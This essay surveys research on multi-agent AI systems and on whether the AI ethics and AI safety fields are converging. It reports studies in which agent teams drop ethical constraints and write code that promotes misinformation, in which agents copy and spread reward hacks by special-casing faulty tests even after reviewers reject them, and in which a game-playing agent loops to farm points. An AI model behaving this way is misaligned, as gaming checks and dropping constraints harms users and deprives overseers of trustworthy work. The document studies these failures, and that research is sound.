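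The other two tasks involved writing software, and the researchers could measure the results directly. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, with less than 5% misinformation. The false articles tended to attract more views, so the two aims conflicted. The other program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, organisations of Opus 4.1 agents got more views and spent less on patients, but they recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis.

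### How a divided task can lose its constraints

In one run of the news task, one agent in a multi-agent organisation wrote documentation stating that the program should limit misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that moved articles with high misinformation scores to the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent that wrote both the documentation and the code. Both programs exceeded the 5% target, but only the organisation's program did the opposite of what its documentation described.

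Shen and colleagues found similar problems in the consultancy. Agents responsible for web searches or financial projections finished their part without considering how the whole plan would affect borrowers. Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails or stopped writing to them. Agents also tended to accommodate one another by adding a warning to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. If an agent working alone refuses a task, the client gets no plan, whereas an organisation can carry on without the member that refused.

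Parfit's principle about acts that together harm people applies to those who know the facts and what others will do. An agent that sees only a request for financial projections does not meet this condition. Training each agent to refuse harmful requests may have no effect when none of the requests looks harmful on its own.

This explanation comes from reading the agents' messages, which show that the overall constraint was lost in particular runs, but not how much of the average gap this accounts for.

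Having agents check one another's work did not always prevent harm in the software team, where each coder needed another agent's approval. In one case, an agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a method that maximised it. The reviewer had written a more balanced method for its own part of the program but approved this one anyway. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not look for conflicts with their own work. Shen and colleagues state that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap, but they give no figures. They leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future research.

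Rearranging the organisation did not help much either. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and random networks. The ethics scores depended much more on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics than on which agents could email each other.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 three months later. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, falling from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, the gap remained because single agents and organisations improved by similar amounts.

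The organisations also lost most of their business advantage in the two settings where the ethics gap closed. Shen and colleagues guess, from the tests that Anthropic reported for the model, that Anthropic had added safety training for agents, particularly for email tasks. Averages can also hide rare failures, and organisations of Opus 4.5 agents still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about an election.

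Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, while the two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no consistent gap. The lack of a consistent gap is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Shen and colleagues stress that not all AI organisations are less ethical than a single agent. They tested no Claude model later than Opus 4.5.

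### How a majority can outweigh a model's own preference

Agents can also influence one another without dividing up work. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). At each step, they picked an agent at random, gave it a list of the opinions the others held, and asked which it wanted to support. The agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory, even of their own previous answers. The study covered nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

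One formula fitted almost all of the models and opinion pairs. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. If 60% hold the first and 40% the second, m is 0.2. The number h is the model's own bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion, and β measures conformity. If β is 0, agents choose at random, and if it is large, even a small lead for one opinion sways nearly all of them. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest.

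The formula adds h to m, so a bias of 0.1 affects an agent as much as an extra lead of 10 percentage points. The table gives the chance that the next agent chooses the second opinion when β is 2, the model favours the first opinion, and most of the group holds the second.

| Share of the group holding the second opinion | Chance of choosing it if h = 0.1 | Chance of choosing it if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
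| 50% | 40% | 23% |
| 70% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 94% | 88% |
| 100% | 97% | 94% |

A majority grows if the chance that an agent chooses its opinion is higher than the share of agents who already hold it, and shrinks if the chance is lower. With a bias of 0.1, a group in which 70% hold the second opinion shifts towards it until about 48 of the 50 agents hold it. With a bias of 0.3, the chance of choosing the second opinion is below its current share in every row, so even a group that unanimously holds it drifts back to the opinion the model is biased towards.

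A majority against the bias can persist only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. The majority must also be large enough to begin with. With a bias of 0.1, it needs to start with more than about 60% of the group, or the group will usually return to the model's preference.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within this limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. De Marzo and colleagues then tested the prediction on 20 random pairs for each model, starting with 95% of the group holding the opinion the model did not favour. The formula correctly predicted which majorities would last and which would fade.

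The paper calls such a lasting majority "misaligned", meaning only that the group has departed from the opinion it would settle on if it started evenly divided. The pairs included cats and dogs, and gun ownership and gun control. If a model slightly favours cats and a group of its copies settles on dogs, the group counts as misaligned even though no one has been harmed. A model's default opinion on gun control is not evidence of what its users or society want. The study shows that conformity can override a preference, which could be an improvement if the model's default were harmful.

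Agents that exchange arguments may behave differently from agents that see only a list. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. In one experiment, they assigned each agent a firm position for or against. Without discussion, every agent from the five models tested stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, agents from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still formed two camps, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents ended on their assigned side.

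De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, so they expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. The discussion experiment supports this only in part, since Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model, held its positions. An agent may also change sides reasonably, in response to a good argument.

Agreement within a group does not prove that its members influenced one another. In another experiment, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents a mixture of starting views. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 converged slightly more when they never heard from each other than when they did. Each agent apparently moved towards the same view by itself, which might have looked like conformity to anyone who saw only the discussion.

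### Speaking order in a simulated credit committee

The experiments so far concern following principles and holding opinions. *Position* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of decision that fair machine learning usually studies. It created 5,760 loan applications by combining 12 names that suggested different ethnicities with five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed every application. All four ran on the same model with fixed instructions.

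In one arrangement, four agents spoke in turn, each saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last speaker made the decision. The share of applications they approved depended heavily on which of the 24 possible speaking orders the researchers used.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
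| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

The paper's main text gives the range for large models as 14 points in one sentence and more than 21 in another. The table uses the full results in the paper's appendix, which support the larger figure. Approval rates were generally lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

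A difference of 21.7 points means that at least about 1,250 of the 5,760 applications got a different decision under the two most extreme orders, even though the applicants' finances were the same each time. An audit of a bank that always used one order would not reveal this, because the bank could treat similar applicants alike and approve every group at the same rate. An applicant rejected because of the order would suffer an individual harm from a design choice unrelated to her.

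In the other arrangement, the agents assessed each application separately and a fifth agent, acting as a judge, combined their recommendations. This removed any effect of speaking order, but the committee built from the smallest model approved 98.3% of applications. It approved about 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all of the others.

Such a committee comes close to demographic parity because it rejects almost nobody. Even if every rejected applicant had belonged to the same one of the four visa groups, that group's approval rate would still have been about 93%, compared with 100% for the others. The committee would easily have passed the four-fifths test, but it was of little use to a lender. It could also harm borrowers, because loans can leave people who are likely to default worse off, as Liu and colleagues showed.

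Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety and fairness depend on how agents interact and not on the size or alignment of the models. Their results support the claim about interaction better than the claim about size and alignment. Model size mattered a great deal. The effect of speaking order was about a third as large in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the smallest one, and a committee built from the larger model avoided approving nearly everyone and distinguished between applicants with low and high credit scores. The study did not compare better-aligned and worse-aligned versions of a model, so it cannot show that alignment matters less than how agents interact.

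One result suggests that agents built on larger models are less likely to correct one another. When agents spoke in turn, those built on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of the errors made by earlier speakers. Agents built on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. If copies of a good model agreed only because they read the same application the same way, speaking order would hardly matter. A bank that adds three more agents to check the first may therefore get very little extra scrutiny.

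### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether agents learn from their teammates to break rules. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. They used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

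Every agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its solution. In most of the experiments, one test was always wrong, so a correct program would fail it, as if a program for adding numbers had to return 5 for 2 + 2. The instructions forbade writing code that treats the test cases specially, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating, a form of reward hacking, meant passing the faulty test anyway, for example by returning 5 whenever the inputs were 2 and 2.

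When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty, so they had no teammate's cheating to copy.

A further experiment traced the cheating to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said that the system would accept any solution that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The first cheats therefore came from how the instructions described success, not from working in a team.

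Teammates mattered once a cheat had appeared in the record. Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats and measured how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid points out that another group of researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the task.

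Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give them permission, or because the code shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Vaid's experiments suggest that both matter. In one, 96% of agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, but 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The code was identical, so permission must explain the difference. But most agents still copied the cheat after reading that it was unacceptable, which suggests that they also used it as a way to pass the test.

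Catching a cheat is not enough to keep other agents from cheating if they can still see it. When Vaid had an AI reviewer check each submission, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop this.

Honest agents could prevent much of the cheating by speaking up early, but an automated check that accepted the cheat influenced agents more than a teammate's correct warning did. When the record did not state whether a cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them in the team chat. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

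The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and its work carried no label showing whether it had been accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final figure at 12%. On another problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Cheating by one agent can spread through a large network,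 but whether it does seems to depend on the problem.

### What the designs can show about real deployments

None of these studies estimates how often agents misbehave in practice, because the researchers chose conditions in which misbehaviour was likely or easy to see. Shen and colleagues wrote tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. Vaid gave agents tests that a program could pass only by cheating, and a company whose tests are all correct might never see that behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues started many groups with a large majority on the wrong side. Bajaj and colleagues gave every speaking order equal weight, although a bank would normally choose one.

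The studies provide good evidence that interaction can change behaviour. Vaid's evidence is the strongest because many of the experiments changed only one label or sentence. Bajaj and colleagues also isolated their cause well by giving the same agents the same applications in different orders. The comparison by Shen and colleagues is less precise because an organisation differs from a single agent in its instructions, the amount of text it produces and the way it divides the work, and any of these could contribute to the gap.

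More realistic studies tend to have less precise controls. The consultancy and the software team, with their roles, emails and shared codebase, resemble products that companies already use. Agents that pick an opinion from a list without giving reasons resemble very little in business, though studying them might help us understand AI accounts on a social network. De Marzo and colleagues needed this simplicity to find a formula that predicts what a group will do.

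All five studies leave out two common features of real systems. Apart from planted teammates, the agents in each group generally ran on the same model, whereas a company may combine models from several developers. Different models might catch each other's mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, which suggests that this would work less well than one might hope. The experiments also had no human manager to read the loan proposal before the bank adopted it, and no engineer to notice that a program recommended mostly false news.

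Agents cause these failures collectively, but the resulting harm can still be individual, as when a committee of agents wrongly rejects one borrower. A lending plan that exploits thousands of poor households does collective harm. The news task comes closest to societal harm, but it measured a program's recommendations, not their effects on readers or on readers' trust in the news.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is beginning to appear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that threats researchers had predicted for groups of agents have now occurred, and that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Incidents can confirm that such failures happen in real use, but they provide little evidence of how often, for the same reasons that incident databases are incomplete.

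Vaid calls for research on how often a first cheat arises in deployed agent teams. A company that keeps its agents' messages and submissions could search them for cases. It could also run past tasks through the exact combination of models, roles and speaking order it plans to use. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ enough, as do gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5, that the company would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed the model.

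## Publication data and surveys on whether the fields are converging

Bajaj and colleagues simulated a credit committee, combining a question from fair machine learning (who gets a loan) with one from AI safety (how AI agents influence one another). A few studies like this could be exceptions. To find out how close the two fields are as a whole, researchers have compared thousands of papers and traced who writes with whom. Others have surveyed experts and the public about which risks worry them.

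### Whether the papers are becoming more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, up to July 2025. The ethics papers are all those from AIES and FAccT, the field's two largest conferences, since both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from an existing collection of safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

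They measured similarity with SentenceBERT, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the similarity of two papers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The comparison used titles and abstracts, not full texts.

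Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated the average similarity between each year's ethics papers and that year's safety papers, and found that it has risen over time. Similarity is symmetric, so this average cannot show which field moved. They therefore also compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of all the ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average embedding of all the safety papers. Most of the convergence came from safety papers moving towards ethics.

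Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat this as a hint and report it only in their supplementary material. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. One could check this by adding papers from an unrelated field, such as chemistry. If those papers also drifted towards the ethics average, writing style would be a likely cause.

A change of subject could have the same effect. A safety paper about a robot exploring a maze shares few words with an ethics paper about loans, but a safety paper about tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice shares many words with an ethics paper about a chatbot's stereotypes, even though the harms are quite different. Some of the convergence may therefore exist only because both fields now study language models.

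### Risks that both fields study

To compare the fields' concerns more directly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks. Nobody else checked these labels, and an abstract may leave out a risk that the paper discusses at length.

They found several risks that both fields study, although the two fields usually ask different questions about them.

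| Shared risk | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can interpret | Whether people can understand an automated decision and act on the explanation | Whether researchers can monitor and control a model by studying its internal mechanisms |
| Misleading benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether tests reveal poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
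| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Secrecy about training data | Use of copyrighted, illegal or abusive material | What models memorise and how well they generalise |
| Conditions unlike those in training | Whether a model remains fair | Whether a model keeps working |

Both fields also study misuse. Safety researchers have done so for longer, but papers at the ethics conferences now cover jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and training data poisoning.

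Other risks appear almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers cover software that manages workers, data collected without consent, unequal environmental harms, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Safety papers cover agents that take dangerous actions while learning, systems that improve themselves, collusion among agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

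Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh group safety risks under headings, none of which covers accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up into a catastrophe. Most of the headings describe technical faults or attacks on one system. The closest entry is on their list of remedies, which includes managing "the systemic risks of real-world AI deployment". They would have had to put a paper on accumulative risk under some other heading, so the labels cannot measure how much safety research is about it.

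### How often papers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four responses to the tensions between the fields. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other field. In disengagement, they avoid discussing it. In compartmentalised coexistence, they present both fields' concerns together without examining where these conflict. In critical bridging, they set out the disagreements and look for problems that both fields can work on.

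The language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how much it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
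| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach. Some argue, for example, that fears of losing control of AI are based on abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers more often combine the two fields' ideas. Because these results come from full texts and a different method, they add support to the finding that safety papers moved towards the ethics average.

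Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they count any paper with two low scores, including papers that had no reason to discuss those tensions. A study of noisy sensors in a robot, for example, has no reason to discuss discrimination, and the safety collection includes an OpenAI paper about a faster way to generate images. The overall disengagement figure of 95.4% therefore shows that explicit discussion is rare, but not that most researchers avoid it on purpose. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field at least in passing.

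The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare groups, and a random 100 of the disengaged papers. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but by then their judgements were no longer independent of the model's. The check of 100 disengaged papers could also easily miss an error rate of 1%. At that rate, about 34 papers would be missing from the other groups, one of which, critical bridging, has only 59.

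The fields seem to overlap most directly on value alignment. About three in ten bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. Some of these bridging papers use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to study whose values a system should follow. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, confrontational papers often dispute that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

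Technical work on robustness rarely engages with the other field. It accounts for a fifth of disengaged papers but none of the bridging or confrontational ones. Researchers can miss problems as a result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of methods that stop a language model from producing toxic speech but can also bias its predictions against marginalised groups. A safety team that tested only for toxic output would count such a method as a success and miss the harm to those groups.

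They also exclude "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, because the term's meaning is still unclear. Any merging of the fields is probably happening there, so their figures may understate how much work connects the two fields.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of content. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

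They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field. The share is lower for each field alone, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a link between the fields counts against both of them but only once in the overall total. These figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have been between the fields.

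The split is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. An author's field depends on the keywords in their papers, and the links between authors come from the same papers. If a fairness specialist and a robustness specialist write a paper full of safety keywords, it shifts both of them toward the "safety" label, and their collaboration between fields starts to look like one within a field. More than half of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The three percentages are consistent only if every author in the calculation belongs to one field or the other, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field.

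Their best-known result is that most connections between the fields run through a few people. The abstract states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of these connections, but the detailed results are about authors. In 88.1% of cases, the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passes through one of the best-connected 5% of authors.

This figure is less striking than it sounds, because it was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, regardless of field. Removing them breaks many of the routes between safety and ethics, but it breaks nearly as many when the labels are random.

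Another of their measures is better evidence of a gap. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller give a single set of figures for 2020 to 2025, so their results show that the fields were separate but not whether the separation was growing or shrinking.

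### How topics can converge while authors stay apart

Papers from the two fields can become more similar without their authors working together. Suppose that in 2019 a safety researcher was studying agents that play video games and an ethics researcher was studying loan decisions. By 2025 both are writing about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. The safety researcher calls this gaming a reward, and the ethics researcher calls it manipulation. Although the two have never met, their abstracts are much more alike than they were in 2019.

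Ideas can also spread through reading. A safety researcher can take a fairness measure from a published paper without writing anything with its authors, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not capture this kind of influence. If researchers in the two fields don't read each other's work either, one field may reinvent concepts and tools that the other already has, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn.

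Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields' topics overlap while their researchers mostly work separately. They point to separate conferences, funders and university departments. Their conclusion is plausible, but their data do not test it, and researchers who share a topic can still differ intellectually. For example, one may study whether a model stays fair when conditions change, and another whether it keeps working. They may disagree about what counts as a failure, and meeting at a joint conference would not settle this.

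### How experts rank the risks

A different kind of convergence would be experts from both fields worrying about the same risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the panel's answers and reasons.

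The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments take no new measures specific to AI.

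| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | A system able to deceive, hack or design weapons, through misuse or malfunction |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Developers or states racing one another |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | People using AI to attack others |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | A few organisations controlling powerful AI |
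| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Systems spreading errors that nobody intended |

The averages are so close that the order means little. The list mixes the two fields' traditional concerns and different kinds of cause. Competitive dynamics is a structural cause, since a developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals. The survey classifies both competitive dynamics and power centralisation as socioeconomic and environmental risks. Experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for two other risks in that group (environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) when they assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

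Overreliance on AI, in which a user becomes dependent on a system or trusts it too much, is closer to individual harm. It ranked 20th for severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first in that list, but only 27% of experts picked them. Multi-agent risks, including collusion and failures that spread from one system to another, were not in the top five on either measure, although 40% of the panel said they had relevant expertise.

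Overreliance has a low severity rating partly because the scale measures total harm. If one rejected job applicant loses $9,000 in wages, the loss counts as negligible. If a million applicants each lose that much, the $9 billion total counts as severe, although no applicant is worse off than the first. The ranking might be very different under Scanlon's contractualism, which compares what each person loses.

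The panel also rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to almost every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The survey is weak evidence about convergence because it took place once and did not compare a safety group with an ethics group. It suggests, though, that many specialists would be hard to place in either group. The average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks. Of the 272 experts, 100 claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals. Many of the experts volunteered, and about four in five came from Europe or North America. People who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

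### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

One reason for hostility between the fields is what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. According to this argument, talent, money and attention are limited, so concern about extinction diverts them from people AI is already harming.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this argument with 10,800 participants. The participants were from the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

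Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current problems.

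This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening headlines make people worry less about other things. Someone can become more anxious about extinction and stay just as anxious about biased hiring software. But the argument is at least as much about foundations, regulators and universities as about newspaper readers, and a foundation with $10 million to give away cannot spend the same dollar on both problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would have to track grants, staff and regulators' time over several years.

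### Measuring individual and collective framings directly

All of these studies compare ethics with safety, or current harms with future ones. Neither comparison separates individual from collective harms, because both fields study both kinds. Ethics papers cover one person's ability to challenge a decision as well as environmental costs to whole communities, and safety papers cover one user's jailbreak as well as collusion among many agents.

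The fields could therefore merge without paying more attention to collective harm. If researchers in both fields concentrated on how a chatbot affects its user's mental health, their papers would become more alike and they might start to write papers together, but they would all be studying harm to one person from one system.

One result from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh comes closer to the distinction between individual and collective framings. They had a language model identify themes in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. The rarest of the 15 themes, discussed in only six papers, was that systems that are safe individually may not be safe together. This theme covers collusion, correlated failures and failures of coordination. About one in seven papers discussed how competition between developers discourages precautions, which is also a structural effect. These counts exclude the disengaged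 papers, some of which study groups of agents. They therefore show that the two fields seldom engage with each other on collective safety, but not how much either field works on it.

A direct measurement would require people to read a sample of papers from each field and year and answer the same three questions about each.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | An identifiable person, a group, society as a whole, or nobody specified |
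| What causes it? | One system, one person's misuse, or several systems or institutions together |
| What do the researchers measure or optimise? | Results for one user, a statistic across groups, or the condition of a whole population |

At least two people should read each paper in full and code it independently, without knowing its field or year. They would need the full text because a paper may open by discussing the future of democracy and then test one chatbot's answers to 500 questions. Other researchers could start from the annotated collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published. Allmendinger and colleagues have sorted AI incidents by whether they harmed individuals, groups or society, which suggests that similar labels could work for papers.

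Researchers would also have to distinguish convergence from a parallel shift in both fields. If the share of papers about structural causes rose from 10% to 30% in safety and from 30% to 50% in ethics, the gap between the fields would still be 20 percentage points. With 100 papers from each field in each year, the margin of error on the gap could be about 14 percentage points, so researchers would need to code more papers or combine several years.

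## Arguments over whether greater capability will bring the framings together

Publication data cover only the past, so forecasts about whether the two fields will converge depend on argument. People who expect convergence may mean any of four things. The fields could study the same problems, test systems at the same level (such as a single model, a team of agents or a whole market), agree on what to optimise for, or agree on which harms to tackle first.

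The fields could converge in some of these ways and not in others. Suppose a company uses a team of AI agents to rent out flats, and a safety researcher and a fairness researcher both test the whole team. The safety researcher wants the agents to follow the company's instructions and hide nothing from it. The fairness researcher wants to know whether tenants from some groups pay more. They study the same problem at the same level but want the agents to meet different targets. If a funder can pay for only one project, the researchers will probably disagree about priorities too.

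### Why agents gave fairness researchers a reason to look ahead

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), a paper presented at the AI ethics conference FAccT, argued for convergence. It urged researchers who had documented harms from existing systems to anticipate harms from systems that need less human direction. Chan and colleagues expected companies and armies to build such systems because supervision is slow and expensive.

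They treat agency as a matter of degree and list four features that increase it, especially in combination.

| Feature | Meaning | Example from the letting company |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so | The company asks for more income and leaves the method to the agents |
| Directness of impact | The system affects the world with no human in between | The agents sign leases without a manager's approval |
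| Goal-directedness | The system acts as if it had a measurable objective | The agents consistently choose whatever raises income |
| Long-term planning | The system makes decisions that depend on one another over time | The agents leave flats empty now to raise rents next year |

Chan and colleagues do not count a factory robot as an agent, even if it runs for months without an operator, because it affects only the product it is making. They define agents without making any claim about consciousness or moral responsibility.

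One of the three expected kinds of harm is systemic and delayed, building up from decisions that each seem minor. There is evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped to raise rents across the United States. A video recommendation system can also cause such harm if it learns to maximise engagement over months, because it then has an incentive to change what its users like.

Collective disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to decide together how to govern themselves. It could happen gradually, much as Kulveit and colleagues later described. Power could instead concentrate in a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors.

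The remaining harms are those nobody has identified yet. In a boat-racing game, an AI system that was supposed to finish the course kept driving in circles because this earned more points. More capable systems are better at finding such loopholes, so new failures can appear suddenly.

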